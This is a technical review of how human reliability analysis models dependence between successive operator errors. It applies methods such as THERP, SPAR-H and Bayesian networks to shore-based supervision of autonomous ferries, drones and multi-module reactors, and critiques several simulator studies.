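If the conditions for complete dependence do not hold, the analyst checks five possible relationships between the tasks: common or coupled systems, closeness in time, the same personnel, the same location and the same procedure. Location includes separate workplaces that share a condition such as low visibility, so two ferries in the same fog would count. The analysis continues if any relationship applies, and at least two apply to the ferries. The analyst must then work out what the first failure changed, such as the time left for the second task, and can discount factors that turn out not to matter. This method seems better suited to remote supervision than assigning 0.55 only because the same person performs both tasks.

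Unless the first error caused the initiating event, IDHEAS-ECA considers dependence between two failures only if they appear in the same accident sequence or in the same minimal combination of failures that leads to harm. If an analyst draws a separate event tree for each ferry, the two misses never appear together, so the analyst never considers whether they are dependent. The estimate for each ferry might still be right on average, but the estimated chance of two collisions within a minute could be far too low.

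The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the US power industry, has its own rules. According to Kim and colleagues, these rules cover crew, the timing of cues and actions, location, stress, available staff and whether the tasks have a "common cognitive" element. Under EPRI's rule, tasks at different steps of a procedure do not have this common element, even if the operator had to follow the same difficult path to reach both steps. Kim and colleagues think this misses a real source of dependence. For the ferries, a collision alert and a stuck gate would probably fall under different steps, while two collision alerts would probably fall under the same step, even if the boats have nothing in common and need unrelated manoeuvres.

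Hamza says that the institute's HRA software is based on an older EPRI method, SHARP1. SHARP1 lists typical conditions for each level of dependence, and the two-ferry case meets several of them at once. One person directs both actions within a short time, which suggests high or complete dependence. But the actions have distinct cues, which suggests low or zero dependence if the workload is also low. The list does not specify which condition should take precedence.

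### A repeated alert and a new vehicle

Now suppose the second alert comes from ferry A again. The crew, time and location are the same however those terms are interpreted, so SPAR-H's table gives complete dependence. A first alert from ferry B gets either complete or high dependence. Rating the repeated alert at least as dependent as the new one is reasonable if the operator misunderstood ferry A's first alert. Someone who has decided that ferry A is reacting to a seagull may well dismiss its next alert too, but will probably consider ferry B's alert separately.

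The order can reverse if the operator simply failed to notice the hazard, because a second alert from ferry A gives them another chance to deal with it. Whaley and Kelly analyse a comparable scenario in which a nuclear plant is losing coolant during a shutdown and the operators first fail to recognise the leak. The operators then have 70 minutes to start injecting water. Before that time runs out, the falling water level disturbs the pumps and sets off alarms. Whaley and Kelly judge that these signs would force the operators to recognise the leak, so they set dependence to zero even though the operators and the plant are the same.

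Whaley and Kelly distinguish slips and lapses from mistakes. After a slip or lapse, such as pressing the wrong button, the operator still understands the situation, and another error is no more likely than before. After a mistake, the operator has misunderstood the situation, and another error is more likely unless something corrects the misunderstanding. An analyst investigating an incident may know which type of error occurred, but Whaley and Kelly acknowledge that an analyst estimating risk in advance usually does not.

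An analyst can average over the possible causes of a miss. Suppose 30% of misses come from a belief that would certainly make the next response fail too, such as "these alarms are always false", and the other 70% have no effect on it. The degree of dependence is then 0.3. With a basic HEP of 0.1, the conditional HEP is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, which is between the moderate and high levels. The 30% is invented, but a simulator study could estimate the real share by asking operators why they did not respond. The share would also differ between a repeated alert and an alert from another vehicle, since a false belief about ferry A's sensors may not extend to ferry B.

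### Should the rules carry over?

One argument for applying the nuclear rules to a shared desk is that the same person answers both alerts, with the same training, interface and procedure, and a flaw in any of these could cause an error on both. The operator can also carry a mindset from one vehicle to the next. Whaley and Kelly list disbelief in the instruments and resemblance to a familiar sequence among the reasons for dependence, and an operator who has cleared 50 false alarms across a fleet is exposed to both. Caution is another reason to apply the rules. Hamza cites NRC guidance under which analysts start by assuming high dependence between human failures in the same sequence, and relax that assumption only after closer study.

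However, an alert from another vehicle brings a new cue and a new situation, and the operator has to make a new diagnosis. Whaley and Kelly argue that THERP's presumption of dependence suits small steps, such as pressing buttons and turning switches. A human failure event in SPAR-H covers a whole group of such steps, and they expect these events to be independent unless a single wrong idea spans both. Missing an alert from ferry A and missing one from ferry B are two such events. The PSFs also already account for much of the desk's effect, and assuming high dependence would count it again.

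The second argument is stronger for unrelated alerts, provided that the PSFs describe the desk accurately. Zero or low dependence then seems easier to defend than the high or complete dependence in SPAR-H's table. The first argument is stronger for two vehicles with the same fault, or for an operator who has stopped believing the alarms, and high dependence is plausible in those cases. But Whaley and Kelly present much of their advice as new and not yet evaluated in practice, and Kim and colleagues note that evidence for dependence itself is scarce. Neither side has a count of how often operators miss ferry B after missing ferry A.

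### What analyses of remote operation have done

The closest nuclear equivalent to a shared desk is a control room for several small reactors. According to Hamza, the company NuScale proposed six licensed operators for up to twelve reactor modules, and supported the plan with simulator tests in which trained staff worked through demanding scenarios. It also reduced the operator actions in its analysis to two, and so avoided assessing dependence between them. Hamza found little literature on the problem and no systematic method for it. His framework links an operator's response to an incident at one module with an error that starts an incident at another.

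*Human Reliability Analysis of a safety operator on an autonomous passenger ferry* (Gargadennec, 2023) applied SPAR-H to the ferry milliAmpere2, comparing an operator on board with one in a control room on shore. Moving the operator ashore lowered the HEP for overlooking an error message from 0.55 to 0.03, but raised the HEP for failing to keep the number of passengers within the limit from 0.17 to 0.71. The control room did not exist yet, so Gargadennec had to guess its PSFs. The analysis calculated every HEP from PSFs alone, without setting a level of dependence, and covered an operator who supervises only one ferry.

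Dependence could still matter within that single crossing. If too many people board, the operator has to persuade some of them to leave, and Gargadennec gives this task the same HEPs as the first. For an operator on board, the probability of failing both tasks is 0.028 if they are independent. SPAR-H's table would give complete dependence, because the person, time and place are the same, and this would raise the probability sixfold, to 0.167. For an operator on shore, whose HEPs are much higher, it would rise only from 0.50 to 0.71. Gargadennec does not combine the HEPs into an overall risk, so dependence introduces no error into his results. He suggests combining them in future work, which would require choosing a level of dependence.

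In *A hybrid human reliability analysis approach*, Sezer, Ahn and colleagues (2024) used CREAM, a Bayesian network and expert judgement to study a ship with no crew on board and an operator on shore. They estimate human reliability for the operation at 0.888, or a failure probability of 0.112. Calculating how often an operator fails with two ships in a row would also require an estimate of the dependence between the two tasks. Squaring 0.112 gives 0.0125, but this assumes zero dependence, as does Grabbe and colleagues' calculation for remote drivers.

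## Errors that share a cause: workload, time and the number of systems supervised

Under THERP and SPAR-H, an analyst raises the human error probability of a task if the previous task failed. A competing view is that dependence is mainly indirect, so the analyst should instead look for performance shaping factors that affect both tasks.

The right response to a first miss depends on why a second becomes more likely. If the first miss disturbs the operator, a colleague can help by taking over ferry A and reporting that it is safe. If the operator is exhausted, that help leaves them just as exhausted while supervising ferry B, and only rest or a replacement would lower the human error probability (HEP).

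### PSFs that build up and linger

Boring (2015), in *A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events*, takes the rival account furthest. He describes the usual assumption as "error begets error" and proposes a model in which performance shaping factors drive every error, with no direct dependence between errors. The model is for dynamic human reliability analysis, in which a computer simulates an incident step by step and recalculates the human error probability as conditions change, instead of following a fixed event tree.

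Some PSFs, such as a cluttered display, stay constant throughout an incident. Others change gradually, like fatigue, or suddenly, like fog. Boring adds that PSFs lag behind their causes and linger after them. Stress, for example, takes time to build up after two boats appear in front of a ferry, and it may last long after the ferry is safe. The operator may therefore handle a second alert well if it arrives almost at once, but badly if it arrives five minutes later. SPAR-H's table cannot represent this, because a longer gap between tasks never raises the level of dependence it assigns.

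Like Ahn and colleagues, Boring allows that stress from a successful action can make a later failure more likely. An operator who has just steered a ferry out of danger may respond worse to the next alert than one who has had a quiet hour.

Performance shaping factors also affect one another, which Boring calls "error spilling". For example, a complex task increases workload, which increases stress. He suggests that this could make the human error probability surge even after the original problem is over.

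Boring offers a framework without numbers. His curve of a rising and falling HEP is hypothetical, and he leaves it to future research to measure how long each PSF takes to have an effect and how long that effect lasts. His exclusion of direct dependence is also partly a difference in terminology. If missing ferry A's alert frightens the operator, a second miss becomes more likely. Boring can record the fright as a change in the stress PSF, while Swain and Guttmann would count extreme anxiety after a failure as direct dependence.

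Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, keep these cases apart by defining three types of dependence:

- Sequential dependence: the second task arises only after a particular outcome of the first. This alone does not change the second task's HEP.
- Static causal dependence: both tasks share a condition, such as a confusing procedure. The first failure is evidence that the condition is bad but does not make it worse.
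- Dynamic causal dependence: the first failure changes a condition for the second task, for example by adding stress or using up time.

The exhausted operator is an example of static causal dependence, and the frightened operator is an example of dynamic causal dependence. One miss can involve both, because an operator who misses an alert through tiredness may then become anxious about it.

### What a miss reveals about the shift

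The earlier example of rested and tired operators shows how much a miss can reveal when it changes nothing. The HEP is 0.005 on nine shifts out of ten and 0.055 on the tenth. Consider the first two alerts on each of 400,000 shifts:

| | Rested shifts | Tired shifts | All shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of shifts | 360,000 | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Operator misses the first alert | 1,800 | 2,200 | 4,000 |
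| Operator misses both alerts | 9 | 121 | 130 |

Operators miss the second alert on 130 of the 4,000 shifts that begin with a miss. This gives the conditional HEP of 0.0325 found earlier, compared with an average of 0.01. Tired shifts are a tenth of the total but account for 55% of the first misses.

After a second miss, the probability that the operator is tired is 93%, and the HEP for the third alert rises to 0.0515. Further misses bring the estimate closer to 0.055, the HEP of a tired operator, but never above it.

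The same calculation works for any mixture of shifts. If m is the average HEP and v is the variance of the HEP between shifts, then:

conditional HEP = m + v/m

In the example, v is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.000225, so the conditional HEP is 0.01 + 0.0225 = 0.0325. The degree of dependence is v/(m(1 − m)), or 0.023, which is less than half of THERP's low level. Reaching the high level with the same average would take far more extreme variation, such as missing about half of all alerts on one shift in 50 and none on the other 49. An operator who occasionally falls asleep at the desk could produce that pattern, but it doesn't resemble ordinary differences in tiredness.

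Bayesian networks extend this reasoning to several conditions at once. In the network that Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh describe, an analyst enters the outcome of task A, and the network updates the probability of each state of the shared condition, Z. It then uses the new probabilities to calculate the HEP of task B:

P(B fails | A fails) = Σ P(B fails | Z) × P(Z | A fails)

In the worked case, a nuclear crew must open relief valves by hand after losing all AC power. The crew must follow the right procedure and then operate the right valves. Both tasks depend on stress and on how well the team works together. The analysts begin with a probability of 0.333 that stress is at a harmful level. They then assume the crew communicates correctly while following the procedure. This lowers the probability of harmful stress to 0.323, and the human error probability (HEP) for operating the wrong component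 falls from 0.000457 to 0.000447.

This is a reduction of about 2%, and an arithmetic error makes it look larger than it is. Updating a probability after a success requires dividing by the overall probability of success, which is 0.987 here, but the paper's calculation divides by 1. Dividing by 0.987 gives 0.327 for harmful stress.

A failure would have been much stronger evidence. The same table of probabilities implies that a communication error would raise the probability of harmful stress from 0.33 to 0.79. The published case does not include this calculation because the crew reaches the valves only if the first task succeeds. A success is weak evidence because successes are so common. In the shift example, handling the first alert correctly lowers the HEP for the second only from 0.01 to 0.0098.

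### Slow responses and deadlines

An operator who is slow to answer one alert may also be slow to answer the next. Song and Kim (2025), in *Dependency assessment in human reliability analysis based on performance shaping factors*, use this to calculate dependence from response times. They count an action as a failure if it takes longer than the time available, and they assume that shared PSFs multiply the duration of every task by the same factor, X:

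time for a task = usual time × X × random variation

If the analyst knows X, the times for different tasks are independent. But Song and Kim treat X as a random variable, because nobody knows which crew will be on duty when an accident happens or how stressed its members will be. The times then vary together, because a crew with a high X is slow at every task.

A deadline can make errors strongly dependent even when an operator's speed varies only modestly from day to day. Suppose an operator typically answers an alert in 10 seconds and has 20 seconds available. Response times follow a lognormal distribution, the skewed bell curve that Song and Kim use. The operator's condition on the day, which affects every alert, and chance, which affects each alert separately, contribute equally to the variation. A change of one standard deviation in either multiplies or divides the response time by about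 1.35. The probability of missing the deadline (the HEP) is then 0.01 on an average day and 0.095 on a day when the operator is one standard deviation slower.

Across all days, the human error probability (HEP) is 0.051. After one late response it rises to about 0.25, because the operator is then more likely to be having a slow day. The degree of dependence is about 0.2, between THERP's moderate and high levels, even though the first response has no effect on the second. The inputs are invented, but the example shows that ordinary variation in speed can create substantial dependence between errors when operators have little time to spare.

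In the nuclear case that Song and Kim analyse, dependence makes failure less likely. Before the reactor vessel fails, a crew must first inject water into the steam generators, then lower the pressure in the reactor coolant system, and finally inject water into that system. These tasks take 100, 50 and 50 minutes on average before any allowance for the three PSFs, which are the operator's experience, stress and the quality of the interface. The HEP for the whole sequence is 0.669 if the task times are independent and 0.575 if they vary together.

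Dependence lowers the HEP here because all three tasks count towards one deadline, which a crew of ordinary speed will probably miss. If the task times are independent, a fast task is often offset by a slow one, so the total stays close to its usual value. If the times vary together, some crews are fast at all three tasks and meet the deadline. Others are slow at all three, but most of them would have missed it anyway. Song and Kim note that with a more generous deadline, dependence could raise the HEP instead.

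The size of the fall is doubtful. The entries in the paper's table of PSF variances and covariances add up to 0.473, which should be the covariance between the logarithms of any two task times, but its final calculation uses 0.763. A smaller covariance would probably produce a smaller fall. The method also covers only lateness, so it would not count an error by an operator who acts on time but steers the wrong way. Two ferries usually have separate deadlines, and in that case shared PSFs make the operator more likely to miss both without changing the average HEP for each ferry.

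### Counting a condition twice

The rival account strengthens the objection that adjusting for PSFs and then adding a THERP dependence level counts the same condition twice. Boring points out that THERP's dependence equations leave out PSFs that might moderate the effect, so the same level applies whether or not the analyst has already allowed for the operator's fatigue.

The shift example shows what this can do to an estimate. The table gives the HEP for a second alert after the operator has missed the first:

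| What the analyst knows | Level added | Estimated HEP | Correct HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator is tired | None | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| The operator is tired | Low | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Only the average over all shifts | None | 0.01 | 0.0325 |
| Only the average over all shifts | Low | 0.0595 | 0.0325 |

An analyst who knows that the operator is tired and still adds low dependence gets a human error probability (HEP) almost twice the correct value. But if the analyst knows only the average HEP, leaving out dependence gives an estimate of 0.01, which is less than a third of the correct value.

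One reply to the objection follows from Song and Kim's method. An analyst who estimates risk in advance knows only how the PSFs are likely to vary. Setting fatigue to its average level gives the right HEP for a single alert, but it does not remove the connection between two alerts on the same shift. An adjustment for dependence can therefore represent what the analyst does not know about the PSFs without counting the known part twice.

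The reply justifies some adjustment, but not necessarily one of THERP's levels. In the last row of the table, low dependence gives almost twice the correct HEP. Where there are data on how the PSFs vary, it seems better to calculate the adjustment from that variation and add a separate amount for any direct effect of the first error. Without such data, an analyst might still choose low dependence as a rough allowance for conditions missing from the list of PSFs. Stating this reason would let another analyst remove the allowance after measuring those conditions.

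### How data could separate the two explanations

A record that an operator missed two alerts in a row is consistent with either account. Checking whether the effect fades with time can help tell them apart. In the shift example, a miss raises the HEP equally for an alert one minute later and for one at the end of the shift, and the effect disappears when a new operator starts. If the operator is instead preoccupied with ferry A, the HEP should return to normal once they stop thinking about it.

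Lingering performance shaping factors (PSFs) make this comparison less clear, because stress from a difficult alert also fades. Researchers could allow for this by comparing operators who missed a difficult alert with operators who handled an equally difficult one. If both groups do equally badly on the next alert, the difficulty of the first alert explains their performance better than the miss does.

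Correcting the first error could also help distinguish interference from fatigue. Suppose a colleague takes over ferry A immediately and tells the operator that it is safe. A lower HEP for ferry B would suggest that worry or unfinished work had been interfering, because the handover would not relieve the operator's tiredness. However, the colleague's sudden arrival could also lower the HEP by making a sleepy operator more alert.

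An experiment could go further and choose at random who fails. Some participants would receive a first alert that nobody could handle in the available time, and the rest would receive an ordinary one. Even a rested operator would fail the impossible alert, so failing it would not be evidence of tiredness. In the shift example, the HEP for the next alert would stay at 0.01 unless something in the first event raised it. The researchers would still have to separate the effect of failing from that of the alert's difficulty.

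Everyday records would take a long time to show whether successive misses are independent. With an average human error probability (HEP) of 0.01, the operator misses the first alert in about 100 of 10,000 pairs. If misses are independent, the operator would also miss the second alert in about one of those 100 pairs, compared with about three under the mixture of rested and tired shifts. Chance could easily hide that difference. Simulator studies use harder tasks partly for this reason, but their HEPs describe harder conditions than most operators face.

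### One ferry or three

The number of systems supervised is also the same for successive alerts. Someone watching three ferries has more displays to check throughout the shift than someone watching one, and other alerts may have to wait while they deal with one. If this makes errors more common, it does so for both the first alert and the second.

Veitch and colleagues tested the effects of five factors: the number of vessels, professional background (navigator or gamer), 5 or 30 minutes of monitoring before the critical event, 20 or 60 seconds to respond, and whether decision support was available. Each participant completed a handover and then a takeover. Performance was worse with three vessels, with 20 seconds to respond and without decision support. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance, and neither professional group did better overall.

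Cheng and colleagues built their 2024 Bayesian network from the same laboratory's experiment, apparently with the same participants, so the two papers are not independent evidence. They used a statistical test to decide which PSFs to connect to each measure of performance. Available time, the warning and the complexity of the task all affected whether participants took control before a collision. The table gives the proportion of trials in which they did not:

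| Time available | Ferries | Warning on | Warning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | One | 0 | 0.25 |
| 20 seconds | Three | 0.25 | 1 |
| 60 seconds | One | 0 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | Three | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over the other conditions, the probability of failing to take control in time is 0.06 with one ferry and 0.31 with three. The number of ferries may not explain the whole difference, because the three-ferry condition also had heavier traffic, with 15 boats instead of fewer than ten. The proportion of failures in each combination of conditions is a multiple of a quarter, which suggests that some combinations had very few trials. Where the proportion is 1, everyone tested failed, but future operators might not.

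The warning and the extra time made a large difference. With 60 seconds available, nobody took control too late, even with three ferries and no warning. Cheng and colleagues also applied a stricter standard than responding before a collision, requiring the ferry to still be at a safe distance from both boats when the participant took control. By that standard, the network gives a probability of adequate takeover of 0.69 with 60 seconds and 0.20 with 20 seconds.

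Cheng and colleagues also used the network to infer the likely conditions behind an error. When they entered a failure both to take control and to steer properly, the probability that the operator had only 20 seconds rose from 0.5 to 1. The probability of the three-ferry condition rose to 0.85, and the probability of no warning to 0.75. This inference from an error to its probable cause produces static causal dependence.

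Their table can therefore give a rough idea of how much dependence shared conditions could create. The next calculation is for two critical events in a row, assuming that every combination of conditions is equally likely at the first and that failing at the first does not itself affect the second.

| What stays the same for the second event | HEP, first event | HEP after a failure | Degree of dependence |
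|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Number of ferries | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Number of ferries, known to be three | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Ferries, time available and warning | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The second row is the most realistic for an analyst who does not know how many ferries the operator supervises. That number usually stays the same through a shift, while the time available and whether there is a warning can change between events. A failure in the first event then raises the HEP for the second to 0.27, because the operator is probably supervising three ferries. But a company normally knows the number. Once the analyst sets it to three, the HEP is 0.31 for both events, and a failure in the first no longer raises it for the second.

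The last row applies only if all three conditions persist, which could happen if a faulty sensor caused late detection and gave no warning on every ferry. The dependence would then be stronger than THERP's high level. Most of it comes from one very bad combination of conditions and would disappear if the company repaired the sensor.

The network has no direct dependence between taking control and steering, and connects them only through performance shaping factors (PSFs) such as available time and boredom. This probably omits a direct effect, because an operator who takes control late has less room to manoeuvre. Cheng and colleagues also exclude from the steering results the ten sessions that ended in a collision before takeover, because the operator had no chance to steer away.

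### Supervising 15 aircraft and controlling three

*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports a series of drone simulations with experienced military operators. It concludes that one person could supervise up to 15 aircraft but control no more than three.

In a study by Porat and colleagues, five operators monitored technical data from aircraft, such as the condition of the engine and the communications link. With paper checklists and five aircraft, they needed five minutes to check each aircraft and found the work exhausting. The researchers then put all the aircraft on one screen and marked abnormal values. The operators detected most faults within about five seconds, even with ten aircraft, and reported losing control only when the researchers added a 17th. In a later version with graphs for tracing the source of a fault, they managed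 only ten aircraft because the tracing took up much of their attention.

The operators had to direct the aircraft's cameras and carry out a mission. Ten operators kept a camera locked on a vehicle 42% of the time with two linked aircraft, compared with 31% with one. When they had to guard a building, follow a vehicle and scan a shoreline with three aircraft, seven of the ten gave up before the end. With extra tools and the simpler mission of watching one building, a single operator could manage three aircraft and missed about 3% of the vehicles entering or leaving. With four aircraft, some operators ignored at least one video feed.

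These limits depend heavily on the task, so they don't give a maximum number of ferries. They suggest that an HEP measured while an operator only watches a fleet will be too low for periods when the operator has to control part of it. The better result with two linked aircraft shows that the number of systems alone is a poor measure of workload.

An average HEP can also hide a pattern like that of the ignored feeds. Suppose four feeds show equally many events, and an operator misses every event on one feed and none on the other three. The average HEP is 0.25, but after a miss the operator is certain to miss the next event on the same feed and catch the next one on any other feed. An operator who misses each event independently with probability 0.25 has the same average HEP but no dependence between errors.

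A smaller study, Arholm's (2019) master's thesis *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, similarly varied the number of vessels, dividing 13 participants into groups that monitored one, three or six ships. Each participant completed four scenarios, three of which contained an incident. Those monitoring three or six ships reported lower situational awareness and higher workload than those monitoring one. With about four people in each group, individual differences could explain much of this. The design is still relevant to research on dependence, which needs the same person to face several incidents.

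### Why a worse average is not a measure of dependence

All of these studies compare average performance under different conditions. This shows whether supervising more systems makes errors more common, but measuring dependence requires knowing which errors occur together. Suppose operators with three ferries miss 31% of first alerts and 31% of second alerts. The proportion who miss both could be anything from 0 to 31%. It would be about 10% if the misses were independent, but the actual proportion can only be found by counting how many operators miss both alerts.

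Data from the ferry experiment may show how many participants failed both scenarios. Veitch (2023) published the raw simulator data, which anyone can download, as *Dataset for: Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. The description lists 32 trials, each covering one participant over two scenarios, so it should be possible to match each participant's two outcomes. The description does not include the number who failed both, and Cheng and colleagues report only proportions for each set of conditions.

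Pairing the outcomes would still leave little data to analyse. If the ten collisions before takeover came from 64 scenarios, two for each participant, independence would predict that fewer than one participant had such a collision in both. Two or three such participants might look like evidence of dependence, but having 20 seconds and three ferries both times could also explain their collisions. An analyst would have to compare people who faced the same conditions, which would leave only a few in each group. The handover also always came before the takeover, so a participant may have failed the second task because nothing had alerted them to the hazard.

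## Measured effects of one task on the next

Replacing THERP's assumed values with measured ones requires counting how often people fail a second task after failing a first. Yang and Park counted such failures among students who operated a simplified nuclear simulator. Their estimates range from about 0.2 to 1, well above THERP's value of 0.05 for low dependence, but they rest on very few errors and a doubtful choice of k.

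### Estimating the degree of dependence

The students followed a written procedure to raise the power of a simulated reactor from 2% to 50%, and had to avoid tripping the reactor. Yang and Park selected 11 important actions from the procedure and examined them in pairs, with 12 to 16 participants for each tabulated pair. Professional operators had rarely made errors on the same simulator.

For each pair, Yang and Park calculate:

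a = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k))

Here w is the number of participants who failed the first action, m is the number who failed both, and k is the basic HEP of the second action. The formula is THERP's general equation solved for a, with m/w as the observed conditional HEP. Yang and Park set any negative result to zero.

They set k at 0.001, SPAR-H's standard value for an action, because their own failure rates may already include the effects of earlier errors. With k this small, a is almost exactly m/w. For example, five participants failed step 8.4 and one of them also failed step 8.7.1, so a is (0.2 − 0.001)/0.999, or 0.199.

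The table shows Yang and Park's eight example pairs. The numbers who failed the first action are calculated from the paper's failure rates, and the last column is calculated from its regression equation, discussed below.

| Steps | Failed the first | Failed both | Estimated a | a from the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 and 8.4 | 4 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| 4.1 and 9.2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
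| 4.4.1 and 4.4.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 5.2 and 6.3.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 6.3.1 and 6.3.2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 6.3.2 and 8.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 8.4 and 8.7.1 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 8.4 and 9.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

Both estimates of 0.53 should probably be 0.50. For steps 4.1 and 8.4, the paper divides the rate at which both steps failed, calculated from 15 trials, by a failure rate of 0.25 for the first step, which is possible with 16 trials but not with 15. The pair that begins with step 5.2 seems to have the same problem.

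The small counts are a more serious weakness, since no more than two people failed both actions in any pair. When two of the four people who failed the first action also fail the second, a 95% confidence interval for the conditional HEP runs from 0.07 to 0.93, which includes THERP's moderate and high levels. For steps 4.4.1 and 4.4.2, the estimate of complete dependence comes from one person.

All eight pairs also include at least one participant who failed both actions, and selecting pairs this way raises the estimates. If only one participant fails the first action, the pair can enter the table only with an estimate of 1. If two actions are independent and two of 15 participants fail each, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one participant fails both, and the formula then gives 0.5 or more.

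The strongest evidence of dependence is for steps 6.3.1 and 6.3.2. Two participants failed both steps and the other 13 failed neither. If the errors were independent, the same two people would fail both steps about once in 105 experiments, although a search through dozens of pairs is more likely to turn up such a coincidence. The steps are next to each other on the same page of the procedure, and the students carried them out in the same display window. An analyst might well treat them as one human failure event, which would leave no second error probability to adjust for dependence.

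### How the choice of k changes the result

The students failed the first actions in these pairs between 6% and 33% of the time, which is 60 to 330 times the assumed basic HEP (k) of 0.001. Earlier errors could explain some of this difference but probably not most of it. A quarter of the participants failed step 4.1, which is the earliest of the 11 actions and so could not have been influenced by any other action on the list. The assumed HEP looks far too low for students on this simulator.

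Step 8.4 shows how much this matters. It is the second action in the first row of the table and the first action in the last two rows, where the paper gives its failure rate as 0.33. With this rate as k, the estimate for steps 4.1 and 8.4 falls from 0.53 to:

(0.533 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.30

This is only a sensitivity check. The rate of 0.33 may include the effects of earlier errors, as Yang and Park argue, so it is not a true basic HEP either.

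Comparing the participants who failed step 4.1 with those who completed it avoids having to choose k. In THERP's full model, a is the HEP after a failure minus the HEP after a success. If the same 15 people performed both steps, including all four who failed step 4.1, then two of those four failed step 8.4, as did three of the other 11. The difference is 0.50 − 0.27 = 0.23. Even this could easily be chance, because if errors were independent, at least two people would fail both steps about 41% of the time.

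### What seems to raise or lower dependence

Yang and Park also used a regression to test whether six features of a pair predict its degree of dependence. They coded each feature as the same or different for the two actions. Four features were statistically significant at the 0.05 level:

| Feature that differs between the actions | Change in a, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Area of the screen | −26 |
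| Type of task | −40 |
| Type of error | −22 |
| Cognitive activity, such as gathering information or executing a step | +28 |

The page of the paper procedure and the type of component had no significant effect. Yang and Park suggest that dependence was higher across different cognitive activities because operators often diagnose a problem and then act on the diagnosis, so the two are parts of one task.

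The result for screen area is relevant to what counts as a different "location" when an operator does every task at one desk. If it holds for remote supervision, giving each ferry its own part of the display could weaken dependence even if the operator stays at the same desk. However, tasks for two ferries with identical displays would still be of the same type and would often involve the same cognitive activity.

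The regression is best treated as exploratory. Its six features account for only 37% of the variation in the estimates (R-square 0.365). It also predicts an impossible 131% degree of dependence for two actions that differ only in cognitive activity and component type. The type of error is of little use to an analyst estimating risk in advance, because the analyst can't know it until the errors have happened.

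The published p-values imply that the regression used about 45 pairs. These pairs reuse the same 11 actions and the same few participants, so they are not independent, and the p-values are probably too small. For six of the eight pairs in the table, the regression predicts more dependence than Yang and Park estimated. The other pairs must therefore have had high estimates on average, which would be surprising if many of them had no double failures, because their estimates would then be zero.

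Yang and Park describe the analysis as preliminary and plan to add data and improve the estimate of *k*. It shows that researchers can calculate *a* from simulator records, but it does not yet provide values to replace THERP's.

### Errors that recur from one trial to the next

In their report *Solutions for Enhanced Legacy Probabilistic Risk Assessment Tools and Methodologies*, Ulrich, Boring and colleagues (2023) at Idaho National Laboratory analysed 27 students' use of the Rancor Microworld, another simplified nuclear simulator. The simulated reactor lost the water supply to its steam generators, and the students had to diagnose the fault and shut the reactor down safely. They worked through up to three trials in 20 minutes, and software compared each logged action with the procedure.

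Ulrich and colleagues looked at errors of commission, meaning actions that the procedure did not call for. Students who made such an error in the first trial were four times as likely as other students to make one in the second trial, and six times as likely to make one in the third. Ulrich and colleagues treat this as empirical evidence of dependence.

Differences between the students could produce the same pattern. Suppose a fifth of them make an error in 55% of trials and the rest in 5%, and no error affects any later trial. A student who errs in the first trial then has a 42% chance of erring in the second, compared with 10% for a student who does not, which is also a fourfold difference. The procedures could contribute too, because each student used only one of three types of computer-based procedure throughout, and some types may have been easier to follow.

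Neither explanation fits the third trial well. The ratio rose from four in the second trial to six in the third, but stable differences between students would have kept it the same, and a fading effect of the first error would have lowered it. The rise may be due to chance or to which students had time for a third trial.

Ulrich and colleagues found no significant correlation between success on one step and an error on the next. They conclude that an early error may lead to more errors later without immediately triggering the next one. But their correlations do not rule out THERP's levels of dependence. Success on the previous step had a correlation of −0.126 with errors of commission and −0.054 with errors of omission, in which the student left out a prescribed action. When two tasks have the same HEP, the degree of dependence equals the correlation between their outcomes, so these figures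 are roughly what an analyst would expect under moderate and low dependence, respectively. The study was apparently too small to distinguish either from zero.

Ulrich and colleagues suggest that multiplying the HEP might be more credible than moving it towards a fixed value, as THERP does. The two methods differ most when the HEP is small. With an HEP of 0.001, a multiplier of four gives 0.004, while THERP's low-dependence formula gives 0.051. A multiplier fails for large HEPs, though, because a probability can't exceed 1, and four times 0.31, the HEP in the three-ferry condition, is 1.24.

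They also say that their result cannot be compared with THERP's values. In fact it can, if the basic HEP is known. For two trials with the same k, an HEP that is four times as high after a failure as after a success means that:

a = 3k / (1 + 3k)

The same ratio can mean weak or strong dependence, depending on k. When k = 0.01, a is 0.03, which is below THERP's low level, and when k = 0.2, a is 0.375, which is between the moderate and high levels.

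Ulrich and colleagues planned to induce errors, first in students and then in licensed operators, to separate the effect of an error from the effect of the person who made it. They also planned a simple, repetitive task outside the nuclear setting that could provide hundreds of trials. They warn that forcing an error may also change shared performance shaping factors such as stress, so these experiments would need careful comparison groups.

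### After a false alert

The two simulator studies and the NRC's newer dependency model concern what happens after an error. But an alert can also change how the operator handles the next one even when they made no error on the first.

Suppose ferry A raises an alert for a boat that is only a reflection. The operator checks the cameras and correctly dismisses the alert, so the task succeeds. After several such alerts, the operator may respond to the next one more slowly or ignore it. This is often called the cry-wolf effect, and it need not involve carelessness. If an operator starts with no idea how reliable the alerts are and the first eight are false, Laplace's rule of succession gives a one in ten chance that the ninth is real. After 50 false alerts, the chance that the next is real falls to one in 52.

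When time is short, a little hesitation can make an operator much more likely to miss a deadline. In the earlier example of response times, an operator typically answered in 10 seconds, had 20 seconds available, and missed the deadline with a probability of 0.051. If distrust adds five seconds to the typical response, the probability rises to 0.25, about as high as it was after a late response in the same example, even though the operator has made no error.

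A model that conditions only on failure cannot represent this effect. THERP's equation for success makes the estimate worse by lowering the HEP after a correctly handled alert. An analyst could instead use the recent proportion of false alerts as a PSF, which would fit Boring's approach.

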